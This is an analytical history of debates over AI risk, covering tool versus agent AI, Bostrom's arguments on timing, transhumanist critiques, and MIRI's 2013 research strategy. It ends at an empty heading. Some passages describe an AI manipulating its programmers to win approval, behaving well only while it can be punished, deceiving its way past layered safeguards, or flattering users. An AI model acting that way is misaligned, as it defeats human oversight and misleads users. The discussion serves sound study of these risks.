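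Yudkowsky conceded that someone could conceivably build a superhuman planner that did not modify itself and whose reasoning people could follow, though he thought this would be hard at the least. He said he did not know how to describe such a system formally. His own plans called for keeping parts of a Friendly AI understandable to its programmers, and he expected this to cause perhaps 30 per cent of the total trouble and possibly make the whole plan fail. Both men wanted an AI whose reasoning people could inspect, but Karnofsky expected this to come from normal good practice, while Yudkowsky thought it would take great effort.

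They also disagreed about the first objection. Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that a group of excellent researchers would miss something fatal. He argued that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and that the number of mistakes to avoid is finite. He wrote that he would be fairly relaxed about the outcome if humanity had 200 years to solve the problem and faced no penalty for wrong guesses. This is a fair challenge to a figure as high as 90 per cent. But Karnofsky's objection rested on there being such a penalty, and a limit on the number of possible mistakes doesn't help much if the first one is fatal.

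### Karnofsky changes his mind

Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that he had gone from being sceptical of work on AI risk to advocating it. He gave the details in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

The most important change was in his view of experts and had little to do with the design of AI. In 2012 he had assumed that experts somewhere had strong reasons for ignoring the institute, and his best guess was that those reasons involved the difference between tools and agents. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning. He began to suspect that their colleagues had no particular counterargument and were uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, he expected AI researchers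 to ignore or ridicule it. Many people took it seriously, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools against it. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise.

This was good evidence against his theory about the experts but only weak evidence against the argument, since researchers who had not thought about the risks could easily have missed a good reply to them.

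Karnofsky also had a technical reason. He now thought reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reached its results. He had recognised both possibilities in 2012 but had thought them unlikely. He did not rule out tools or retract his claim that a tool would be safer if someone could build one. He wrote only that he saw "a greater risk that this approach will prove infeasible". He still thought much of the community undervalued feedback from practical trials, though he now had more hope for work that lacked it.

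### From chatbots to agents

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, answered questions in text and left the user to decide what to do with the answers. In this respect Karnofsky's expectation was more accurate than the institute's. ChatGPT could write essays, explain physics and produce working code, though nobody had written a central utility function for it.

This stage did not last long. In the spring of 2023 a programmer released Auto-GPT, an open-source program that prompted a language model for the next step towards a goal, carried out that step, gave the model the result and repeated the process. This was the master program that Tallinn had described in 2011. Early versions often got stuck, but AI companies soon built more reliable programs of this kind and trained their models to work in them. By 2026 people widely used commercial models as agents that wrote and ran software,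 operated web browsers and worked for hours on a single task.

Yudkowsky's point about the time and effort human advice takes explains much of this change. As an invented example, suppose a task has 200 steps, each of which takes a model five seconds to do and a person a minute to check. The agent alone finishes in about 17 minutes. With a person approving every step, the task takes more than three and a half hours and occupies that person for most of it. An employer who trusts the agent even moderately has a strong reason to stop checking. A system administrator had already written on LessWrong in 2012 that he routinely built programs to answer a question and, once they did so reliably, let them act with as little human input as possible.

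Karnofsky had expected people to connect a tool to the world only when they were very confident it was safe, and thought that those who might do so earlier would mainly be reckless people pursuing power. Instead, ordinary companies did it for customers who wanted work done, while acknowledging that their methods of controlling the models were imperfect. Karnofsky was more accurate in writing that developers might gradually give a tool more autonomy, one area at a time, as they gained experience with it. Many coding agents first asked permission for each command, and later versions let users approve whole classes of commands in advance.

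Tools may still be safer than agents, even though agents have spread. A version of a model that only displays its plans gives a person the chance to reject them, which helps whenever the person can judge them. But the hope that this protection would last without anyone requiring it has failed. As Karnofsky said, one line of code separates a tool from an agent, so anyone with access to the tool can also have the agent. A rule that AI may only advise would have to bind every developer and user who stood to gain by ignoring it.

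Experience has not shown that a tool's reports are harmless, either. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it too flattering. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model took no actions in the world, but its developers had trained it to produce text that people reacted to favourably, which is close to the kind of selection Yudkowsky had warned about. Karnofsky's fixed procedure for displaying results would have avoided this, but nobody knows how to get fluent explanations from such a procedure.

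Calculating and acting have also become harder to separate. In Karnofsky's program, the same lines predict and score whether the last line displays the result or executes it. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to complete long tasks, and this training changes the network that does the planning. If a developer restricts such a model to displaying its plans, those plans still come from a network shaped by rewards for acting. A user can refuse to carry out the plans, but can no longer assume, as Karnofsky did of Google Maps, that nothing in the program favours one choice by the user over another.

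## Rival priorities among futurists and transhumanists

Karnofsky argued with the Singularity Institute about which kind of AI would be safe. Many futurists and transhumanists who knew the institute well had a more basic complaint, that it put the wrong problem first. Some wanted AGI sooner, because people were dying of diseases it might cure. Others wanted to improve human minds before anyone built artificial ones, or feared human malice more than runaway machines. A few thought nobody could make a superintelligence friendly.

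### The cost of delay

Goertzel ended his 2010 essay on the Scary Idea with a reply to the commenter who had likened his work to the Holocaust. In the IEET version, he wrote that anyone who avoided building a beneficial AGI because of speculative worries was "killing my grandma". He expected AGI to cure diseases and greatly lengthen life, so each year of delay would mean deaths that an earlier AGI could have prevented. He also doubted that waiting was safe, because unaided human minds might not cope with the other technologies people were creating.

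Seven years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) had estimated a far greater loss from delay. He imagined a civilisation that settles the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy and has about 10^13 stars. If each star supported ten billion people, 10^23 could live there at once. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so each second of delay loses more than 10^13 potential lives. If computers around each star ran simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

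This looks like an argument for speed at any price, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay uses up very little of the available time, whereas extinction loses all of it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the settled period would end a billion years from now and that humanity has a 50 per cent chance of reaching it. One extra percentage point of survival makes up for a delay of d years as long as

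0.51 × (1,000,000,000 − d) > 0.50 × 1,000,000,000

which holds for any d below about 19.6 million. Bostrom's own figure is that one percentage point less risk is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A utilitarian who counts future people should therefore care about safety almost to the exclusion of speed.

Goertzel, however, was talking about people already alive. On a *person-affecting* view, our duties are to people who exist or will exist anyway, and we do no wrong by failing to create more people. Bostrom conceded in 2003 that someone with this view would have to balance safety against speed, because living people might die of old age before the benefits arrived.

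Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to calculate that balance. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

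(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or, in other words, when x is below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

People could also wait for safer methods. Suppose, for example, that the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 per cent, while about one person in 40 dies. Waiting is worthwhile at first, but the gain shrinks as the risk falls. At a risk of about 20 per cent, another year of waiting loses as many expected years of life as it saves, so the best delay is about nine years. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best delay is also usually less than ten years. For many settings, he favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full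 use.

The model measures outcomes only by expected years of life, which has some strange implications. Killing 96 per cent of humanity with certainty so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would count as an improvement, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes the step. The comparison with surgery is weak on this point, because a patient who agrees to an operation risks only their own life.

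In a note to the online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that an overall judgment would need to include factors he did not cover, and he has not retracted the 2003 argument. The two papers recommend different delays because they consider the interests of different people.

### Merging with machines

Ray Kurzweil expected humans to avoid being replaced by becoming superintelligent AIs themselves. According to the magazine Reason (2007), he predicted that people would do this by adding enough computer intelligence to their own, starting before 2050. Hibbard, who reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005, thought it was good but inadequate on the dangers of AI.

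In his Singularity Summit talk *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, the sociologist James Hughes (2007) recommended human enhancement as a safeguard against AI. Hughes directed the IEET and placed himself in the "lefty" wing of transhumanism. He argued that we know how human minds think and that some of them are already friendly. If people raised their own intelligence, they might stay ahead of the machines, and human brains could remain part of whatever system controlled the machines. He also wanted to find ways to reduce violence and lack of empathy in people, since a superintelligent human without a conscience would be dangerous too.

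Hughes knew his audience would answer that an AI could improve itself far too quickly for this to work. A brain implant needs years of trials, and a child with improved genes needs about two decades to grow up. His plan therefore requires either a slow takeoff or some way of holding AI back.

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis thought the idea of human enhancement failed because technology could so vastly outcompute the brain. In August 2012 he broke with the transhumanists in an essay for the magazine of the transhumanist organisation Humanity Plus. 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012) quotes his complaint that technology would not augment humanity but "drown" it. His example was a cubic millimetre of sand, which contains nearly 10^20 atoms. If each atom stored one bit and switched 10^15 times a second, the sand would process nearly 10^35 bits a second. De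 Garis estimated the brain's rate at 10^16, so the sand would be more than a quintillion (10^18) times faster.

Nobody knows how to build such a computer, and processing bits is not the same as thinking. But even a much smaller ratio would be a problem for Kurzweil's plan. If the artificial part of a merged mind does 99.9% of the thinking, its design will largely determine what the whole mind wants. The engineers would still have to work out how to specify good goals.

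Enhancement without merging has since gained support from the most pessimistic side of the debate. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide humanity through the eventual transition. The ban would give enhancement the time it lacked under Hughes's plan.

### Copying a brain first

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, would copy a particular person's brain into software so exactly that the copy had the same goals and behaviour. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argued for doing this before anyone built AGI. She did not expect a world of emulations to last, because emulations could design AGI faster than biological researchers. She asked whether AGI would turn out better if emulations built it.

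She thought it probably would. Emulations would be more or less human, so people could prepare rules and safeguards for them in advance. Emulated researchers would also have more time to work on safety. Salamon imagined an arms race in which the leading project is four years ahead and has enough hardware to run its emulations at 1,000 times human speed. Its researchers would experience 4,000 years before their rivals caught up. That figure applies only to mathematics and programming, though, because physical experiments would take as long as before.

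Operators could also test an emulation, restore it from a saved copy and test it again, which nobody can do with a living person. Salamon recognised that this was morally troubling. A government could use the same method to reset workers whenever their loyalty weakened, and a clan of identical copies might seize power.

She was most uncertain whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs fast hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, the study of how brains process information. She thought neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and the easiest to speed up with more money. But progress in any of the three would also help people build what *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) calls *neuromorphic* AGI, a system based loosely on the principles of the brain. Engineers could build such a system using the brain's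 methods of learning without copying anyone's values.

An example with invented numbers shows how supporting the safest technology could make the world less safe. Suppose the future has a 70 per cent chance of going well if emulation comes first, 50 per cent if AGI built from scratch does, and 30 per cent if neuromorphic AGI does. Extra funding for neuroscience makes emulation five percentage points more likely to come first and neuromorphic AGI ten points more likely, while AGI built from scratch becomes fifteen points less likely. The shift to emulation raises the chance of a good future by one percentage point (0.05 × 0.2), but the shift to neuromorphic AGI lowers it by two (0.10 × 0.2), for a net loss of one point.

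This worry was common around the institute. At workshops after one Singularity Summit, everyone reportedly wished uploads could come first, but saw no way to get them without unfriendly brain-like AI arriving first. A later essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, argues that solving nearly all the problems would be very beneficial, but solving between 5 and 95 per cent of them would do harm.

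Some people still pursue the strategy. Sandberg co-hosted the Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, where participants considered whether faster work on emulation and brain–computer interfaces might reduce the risk from AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, by contrast, argues that emulations would probably never compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. It also argues that most of their value would depend on a global moratorium on AI lasting until emulation matured, and that such a moratorium is unlikely. Developers have meanwhile built very capable AI by training neural networks on huge amounts of data, without detailed brain scans, so emulation now has little chance of coming first unless governments stop AI development.

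### People as the nearer danger

Goertzel was much more worried about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for massive destruction than about a hard takeoff. J. Storrs Hall (2006), in *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?*, feared that companies would hand over control to AI without any malice. Companies already used decision-support systems whose algorithms no manager understood, and he thought such systems would soon make more profitable decisions than managers. Hibbard wrote in 2016 that he had long considered AI's social and political dangers more serious than its technical ones. A year later, he said he feared automated political propaganda most.

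Hughes pointed out that software did not have to be intelligent to cause trouble. The Storm Worm was in the news the week of his talk. It had taken over as many as two million computers, and when security researchers tried to examine the network of infected machines, it flooded their computers with traffic. Hughes wanted governments and security firms to build on their existing antivirus systems to detect and counter self-willed machine intelligence.

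Goertzel had named nanotechnology and biotechnology as threats too. The argument in *Astronomical Waste* suggests a reply to anyone who would deal with the nearest dangers first, because it implies that what matters most about a disaster is whether humanity can recover. An engineered disease that killed 99 per cent of people would leave about 80 million to rebuild. A superintelligence that wanted the earth's resources might leave nobody, and any survivors would still have to contend with it. This reply works only if the danger from AI is reasonably likely, which Goertzel disputed.

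The two kinds of danger are also hard to separate. Salamon quoted Yudkowsky's joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. If the threshold were 160 today, about 250,000 of the world's eight billion people would reach it on the usual IQ scale. After 30 years the threshold would be 140, and about 30 million people would reach it. If the joke is even roughly right, one careful project with a safe design is not enough, because somebody else will eventually be able to build a dangerous AI. Goertzel believed advanced AGI would help stop such people, which makes it important who gets it first.

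### Was Friendly AI a mistake?

De Garis called the idea of a superintelligence that stays friendly through every change to itself "ridiculous, utterly human oriented, naïve and intellectually contemptible". He gave five reasons, as 33rd Square reports:

- People cannot anticipate the motives of a mind trillions of trillions of times more capable than theirs.
- A machine near human level will be too complex to understand without running it, and by then it may be too late.
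- Engineers will use evolutionary methods, whose results are unpredictable.
- Cosmic rays will damage molecule-sized circuits and change the machine's goals.
- Politicians will ban such machines whatever the institute tells them.

The point about cosmic rays is the easiest to answer. Engineers can store three copies of a value and use whichever value at least two copies share. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that two or more are wrong is about three in a trillion. An AI with a reason to protect its goals would presumably take such precautions. 33rd Square considered the argument about politicians the weakest, since someone would build the machine anyway.

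The argument from unpredictability is better. De Garis expected advanced AI to consist of enormous neural networks that even their makers did not understand, which was a more accurate forecast than the institute's hope for designs with provable properties. But it is a strange reason to dismiss the institute, which also thought such systems were dangerous. If nobody can make them safe, that is a reason not to build them, and someone has to find out whether they can be made safe.

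Aaron Saenz, the main writer at the website Singularity Hub, was sceptical too. According to The New Atlantis, he thought the belief in friendly AI was left over from Isaac Asimov's robot stories. But Asimov's robots follow three fixed laws, and Yudkowsky had argued at length against giving an AI a short list of rules.

Hall thought a machine could become good without anyone designing it to be. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, he argues that people have grown better as they have grown smarter, and that AIs will evolve a morality beyond ours. This contradicts the orthogonality thesis. His appeal to history also has the same weakness as Goertzel's, since everyone who took part in that progress had a human brain and depended on other people. His example of the corporate computer weakens his case too, since companies selecting systems for profit would not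 obviously make them virtuous.

### The dopamine drip

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York, accepted that AGI was possible but thought the best-known disaster stories made no sense. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) takes its title from a story about an AI that pursues its goal of maximising human pleasure by putting everyone on an intravenous drip. This AI would have to be clever enough to overpower humanity yet believe that benevolence could mean forcing people into something they violently opposed. Loosemore wrote that if a person proposed the same plan, we would call it insanity rather than superintelligence.

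He traced the argument to an exchange between Hibbard and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learned to recognise human happiness from pictures of smiling faces and then filled the galaxy with molecular smiles. Hibbard replied that an AI able to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Loosemore suggested adding code that made the AI check its interpretation with its programmers. Yudkowsky had considered something similar and thought the AI might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore answered that the AI would have to ask them about that plan first.

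A rule that covered every plan would prohibit secret brain surgery, but its designers would still have to define which actions need approval and which ways of getting it are acceptable. Any conversation changes the programmers' brains a little, so the rule would have to distinguish an honest explanation from a manipulative one.

Loosemore blamed the stories on an assumption about design. A system of the type he called "Canonical Logical AI" stores facts as statements, derives new ones by logic and maximises an explicit utility function. People who wrote about such systems tended to assume that they would never doubt their own conclusions. He preferred "swarm relaxation", in which huge numbers of simple units adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Goals in such a system would be spread across many units and sensitive to context, so one badly worded instruction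 could not control the whole system. He noted that no logical system had reached human-level intelligence, whereas the roughly seven billion human minds were, in his view, swarm relaxation systems.

The world's seven billion people show that swarm designs can be intelligent, but they include tyrants and murderers. MIRI's side also answered that a machine, like the paperclip maker, may understand people and still not care what they want. Its understanding also can't help at the start, because programmers must set an AI's initial goals before it is clever enough to advise them.

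Sotala had argued in 2012 that an AI would struggle to form humanlike concepts, but he ended up between the two sides. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala (2015) agreed that an AI with such a literal understanding of "happiness" would have failed much simpler tests years earlier, such as putting a red block on a green one. Programs trained on simple language tasks had also learned a good deal about the world as a side effect. He still thought an AI could do harm through indifference, as people do when they build houses over ants' nests. But he no longer endorsed the strong claim that giving an AI the right values was so hard that even careful experts would probably fail.

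Sotala defended a weaker claim, that human values are harder to absorb than most other concepts. He described someone with almost no emotional empathy who had long assumed that crying was a deliberate trick for winning sympathy. This person was socially successful and even charming, and discovered the mistake only when a partner cried in their arms. An AI could likewise behave well for years while misunderstanding why people act as they do. It might also behave well only while people could punish it, as some humans do until they gain power. It might drift away from human values because it has different needs. For example, an AI that never eats might change its mind about the moral status of cows much faster than people who enjoy beef. Sotala now thought that some of humanity's brightest minds would probably solve the problem if they worked on it carefully.

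Large language models resemble Loosemore's swarm more than the literal-minded nanny, because they interpret vague requests in context and spread their knowledge across many units. Sotala asked whether an AI behaves well because it has the right values or only because supervisors are present, and that question remains open for these systems.

### Faith and politics

Hughes agreed with the institute that AGI was likely and dangerous. His main criticism in 2007 was that its thinking showed a *millennialist* bias, which he recognised from his study of religious and political history. He named the bias after movements that expect the world to be transformed suddenly and completely. People at the summit would admit that the Singularity might be a catastrophe and then insist on going full speed ahead because the first AI would be Friendly and would provide for everyone, a hope he called the "techno-rapture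 of the nerds".

Hughes thought fear of catastrophe could be rational, as when someone who worries about nuclear war works for arms control. He objected to the belief that three people in a computer laboratory could solve the world's problems on their own. He wanted futurists to talk to the officials who already restricted exports of supercomputers and encryption software, and to fund studies of AI's social effects. The Human Genome Project had spent 5 per cent of its budget on similar studies of genetics. He also proposed licences for people who wanted to use dangerous mental powers, public control of the most powerful AIs, and a share of the income from automation for everyone.

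A belief can resemble religion and still be true, so the resemblance does not show that the institute was wrong. Hughes admitted that he too believed in AGI for reasons that were not entirely rational. His political argument was stronger. Even a perfect theory of Friendly AI would do little good if governments and companies had no reason to use it, and the institute's early research list included nothing about how to persuade them. But his own proposals were incomplete too, because licences and export controls restrain an AI only while people can still enforce them.

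The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a much harsher critique from outside the community in 2024. According to Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), they trace the AI safety movement's roots to eugenics through a group of overlapping ideologies abbreviated as TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. They argue that the promise of utopia and the threat of apocalypse both drive believers to build AGI first. Silva adds that only eight of 2,182 AI safety papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 mention race, although part of the gap arises because the study's definitions assigned work on discrimination to ethics. A futurist's reply, Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism*, calls TESCREAL a "lazy concept" that stereotypes varied communities. Goertzel, Hughes and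 Yudkowsky would all fit the label but wanted very different policies, which is a good reason not to treat them as one movement. However, this does not answer the charge that their idea of catastrophe overlooks harm to particular groups.

### The Extropians meet again

On 9 January 2026, Max More, Natasha Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky, all veterans of the Extropians mailing list, met online to debate AI. *An extropian festival* (2026), a Mindplex Magazine account by a writer who openly sides with the transhumanists, shows that some of the arguments had changed little. Max More said, as Goertzel had in 2010, that everyone alive was dying of ageing and that AGI could help.

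Yudkowsky now regarded Friendly AI as a failed project, because developers had built large language models whose inner workings nobody could inspect well enough. He thought a superintelligence built this way would inevitably cause human extinction. Loosemore had expected AI to be safer if its goals were spread across many units, but Yudkowsky despaired mainly because such systems were so hard to inspect. Others hoped language models would help researchers build a more transparent kind of AGI.

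They also disagreed about how much protection is enough. Yudkowsky's opponents favoured what safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model, in which several imperfect safeguards each catch failures that others miss. If four safeguards each miss one failure in ten, and do so independently, only one failure in 10,000 gets past them all. Many more can get through if the safeguards share a weakness. For instance, if all four depend on honest answers from the AI, a single successful deception defeats them all.

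Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that defied a ban. He would consider the policy a success if humanity survived, even after a conventional war. The other side preferred a "technological immune system" of defences such as vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against harmful AI. Some also suggested that people should enhance their own brains or merge with AI, but Yudkowsky remained sceptical.

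Vita-More remarked that the four debaters were good people who had known one another for decades, and yet "We're not aligned." The Mindplex writer took this as a sign that humans could also live with AIs whose values differed from theirs. But the four had roughly equal power, and none could have overruled the others.

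## Proof or testing: the 2013 argument over MIRI's strategy

In 2012, the Singularity Institute was running a conference, training people to reason better, writing about strategy and looking for gifted mathematicians, all on less than a million dollars a year. Early in 2013, as it became MIRI, it gave up most of this work to focus on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Three people who shared its general concern about AI safety thought it was making mistakes, and in October they explained their reasons to its leaders.

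### What a donation could buy

Muehlhauser's *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction* (2012) introduced a series of projects that donors could fund, with estimated costs. They included a scholarly wiki, short primers and more research on strategy. His *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* (2012) suggested approaching people whose work might lead to AGI, such as Shane Legg and the neuroscientist Henry Markram.

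The most ambitious project was a team that might one day build Friendly AI. Muehlhauser's *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012) calls the members it would need "superhero mathematicians". They had to be about as good at mathematics as International Mathematical Olympiad medallists, as well as trustworthy, altruistic, determined, unusually rational and too committed to leave for a hedge fund. Muehlhauser thought the number of such people on Earth might be close to zero, so the institute would have to train some. It would recruit for mathematical ability first, because he considered that the hardest trait to change, then teach candidates about AI risk and rationality and give the best of them a three-month trial. He argued that these people would be useful even if the institute later decided not to host a team.

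Many readers asked why he cared so much about olympiads. Another commenter raised a more serious objection. The plan seemed to call for one philosophical thinker, Yudkowsky, surrounded by mathematicians, and the commenter asked who would catch his philosophical mistakes. The commenter thought the institute should not build the team at all unless it could find a second philosophical thinker.

In January 2014 Yudkowsky defended rationality training to Karnofsky, explaining why he still divided his efforts between MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which had grown out of the institute's training work. He expected strange emergencies that nobody had planned for to decide how the future went, and he saw CFAR as a "generalized weird emergencies handler". According to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky replied that making people wealthier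 and happier also helps a society cope with surprises, and has a much better record than long-range planning.

### Why mathematics?

By early 2013 CFAR was a separate organisation, and Singularity University, a California training company, had bought the Singularity Summit. Most of the proceeds went into a special fund for Friendly AI researchers, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). In April, MIRI (2013) said it would also do less public outreach, since FHI and a new centre at Cambridge could do it with the prestige of famous universities.

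That left several kinds of research. MIRI thought it had enough introductory writing, with Bostrom's book on the way. It valued good work on strategy but found it hard to buy, because few people had the ability and most existing analysis was known only to a few insiders. Such work also rested on assumptions that many academics rejected. Philosophical problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, were so confusing that nobody could yet state them precisely. By contrast, a mathematician could understand a well-stated problem quickly and might enjoy it without sharing any of MIRI's fears. When MIRI posted a draft of its work on probability and self-reference, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, commented within hours. MIRI hoped that the philosophical problems would eventually become mathematical ones, as the nature of information had through Claude Shannon's work.

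These are mostly reasons why mathematics was easy to commission and likely to attract attention. They do not show that the problems MIRI could state precisely mattered most for safety.

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky each gave a more personal account at the October meeting, which MIRI published as a transcript. Yudkowsky had essentially one reason. Civilisation was not dealing with the problem of Friendly AI, he did not expect that to change, and so MIRI should "just go do it". Muehlhauser agreed that nobody else would make the technical progress, but he had several other reasons:

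- *Strategic knowledge.* He expected to learn some things only by trying to design a Friendly AI, such as how much harder it is than designing any other AGI, and how likely a failed attempt is to produce something worse than a paperclip maker.
- *Recruitment.* Technical problems attracted very clever people, who might then think about strategy too. He was getting some workshop participants to join a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence*.
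- *Academic attention.* Universities took more notice of technical results than of strategic analysis.
- *Division of labour.* FHI, CFAR and the Centre for Effective Altruism had taken over much of the institute's earlier work.

MIRI continued to work on strategy. Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it, and MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) lists a paper on AI arms races among the year's output. But MIRI's main activity was a series of small workshops, which it expected to cost about $5,000 each. It preferred workshops to immediate hiring because they were a cheap way to find out which people and problems were productive.

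### The case for secrecy

Outside mathematicians could help only if MIRI told them what the problems were, and in June 2012 the institute had been reluctant to tell them everything. Muehlhauser's *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* (2012) argued that much of the technical agenda should stay secret, for the same reasons that someone might hide the DNA sequence of an artificial supervirus. He wanted to publish the safe part, which included formal accounts of value extrapolation, economic models of self-improving systems, and ways to infer a utility function from realistic models of how people decide. He estimated that this would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own, and $40,000 for other contributors.

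The argument for secrecy depends on what Friendly AI research consists of. In October 2013 Yudkowsky estimated that about 10 per cent of the work was on the "meta-utility function", the rule by which an AI would work out what to value. The other 90 per cent was building the rest of the AI so well that the rule kept working as the AI improved itself. Anyone who wanted an AGI and did not care about safety could use much of that 90 per cent. This is also why Muehlhauser wanted recruits who would not take what they knew to Google.

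One hostile commenter on the proposal thought the institute incompetent but unintentionally supported its caution. The commenter pointed out that existing AI programs were safe partly because nobody knew how to make them maximise a quantity in the real world. A formal method for defining such a quantity, which the institute hoped to find, would therefore be a step towards the disaster it feared.

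Publication also carries a less direct risk. A mathematician who takes up a published problem because it is interesting may keep working on it when it becomes a problem about making AI more capable.

But few people can check secret work. Wei Dai's warning about mistakes in security proofs applies even more to a hidden theory of Friendly AI, which would get far less scrutiny than published cryptography. Secrecy also makes progress hard to judge. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research that year as in all earlier years combined. He added that, counting unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress between 2000 and 2012 than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013, a claim donors had no way to test. One reader of the 2012 proposal asked whether MIRI still censored its agenda, and whether other organisations with a different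 policy accepted donations.

The comparison with a virus is also too strong, because a DNA sequence gives complete instructions, while the institute had a list of questions it could not answer. Secrecy would make more sense for a particular result that clearly brought AGI closer than for most of a research agenda. Goertzel and Pitt went to the other extreme and wanted the AGI itself to be open source. In 2013 MIRI took a middle course, publishing problems about logic and decision theory that seemed of little help to anyone building an AGI.

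### Does safety have to come first?

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. Amodei had joined Karnofsky's 2011 call with Tallinn and would later co-found Anthropic. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he, Steinhardt and Amodei often complained about MIRI's strategy without being sure what it was. MIRI published a summary of the group's disagreements. Steinhardt wrote the first draft, but Yudkowsky thought it misrepresented him in places, and the final version mostly prints each man's wording of his own view.

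Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope that giving safety results to an AGI project on the brink of disaster would make its machine safe. He thought the project would need to have taken safety seriously from the start. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, which engineers design differently from ordinary programs because they need guarantees about what it will do. He thought the fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and specialised programs, which nobody would choose if they wanted such guarantees.

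Steinhardt saw a tradeoff between technical research and persuasion. The more technical research people do on safety, the later in a project they can add it. Building it in from the start requires the least research but means persuading far more people to work that way. This was awkward for MIRI, which had just cut its outreach. A design that has to be safe from the start does little good if the leading projects don't know about it, unless MIRI or an ally builds the AGI.

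Yudkowsky wanted the most rigour in the parts of an AI that choose its actions or rewrite its code, because a mistake there can permanently change the system's purpose. Other parts can be much looser. If one component searches for mathematical proofs and the rest of the system checks them, it hardly matters how the component finds them, provided it is not a hostile superintelligence able to break out. Designers who start from a Friendly architecture know which parts need less rigour. He thought designers who start with a powerful mixture of methods might later reuse some of the pieces, but probably could not make the whole system Friendly.

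### May a learned vision module sit inside a Friendly AI?

Amodei tested this with an example. Suppose that within 10 or 20 years Google builds a vision system that performs about as well as the human visual cortex. It has learned statistically from data, nobody fully understands its internal workings, and customers use it to fly planes and steer robots. Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would put it inside a Friendly AI.

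Yudkowsky said he would be "basically happy" with a learned module if engineers understood the learning algorithm, the learned numbers were separate from that algorithm, and the module only formed beliefs about what was in front of it. He would be much more nervous about a learned system that controlled the AI's own thinking. He would also worry about a module produced by many programs mutating and competing in ways nobody could follow. Amodei answered that Google was unlikely to build anything like that, and Yudkowsky agreed that hardly any modern algorithm fitted the description. But his reassurance applied to the computers of the day, and he would worry far more about the same algorithms running on a computer the size of the moon.

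On this question they were closer than they had expected, but they still disagreed about whether beliefs are safer to learn than values. Steinhardt suggested that if an AI had the right rule for inferring what to value, its conclusions about values should be no more fragile than its others. Yudkowsky replied that with beliefs "reality bites back". An AI that comes to believe that objects fall upwards will soon make bad predictions, and it can use the parts of itself that still work to notice the fault. But if an error changes a tenth of its utility function, no prediction fails, and the other nine-tenths gives the AI no reason to object.

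This is a good reason to treat perception and choice differently, but it applies only if designers can separate the two. Yudkowsky's permission was for a module that reports what it sees to a separate decision-maker, so it would not extend to a single network that learns to see and act together.

### A thousand clean trials

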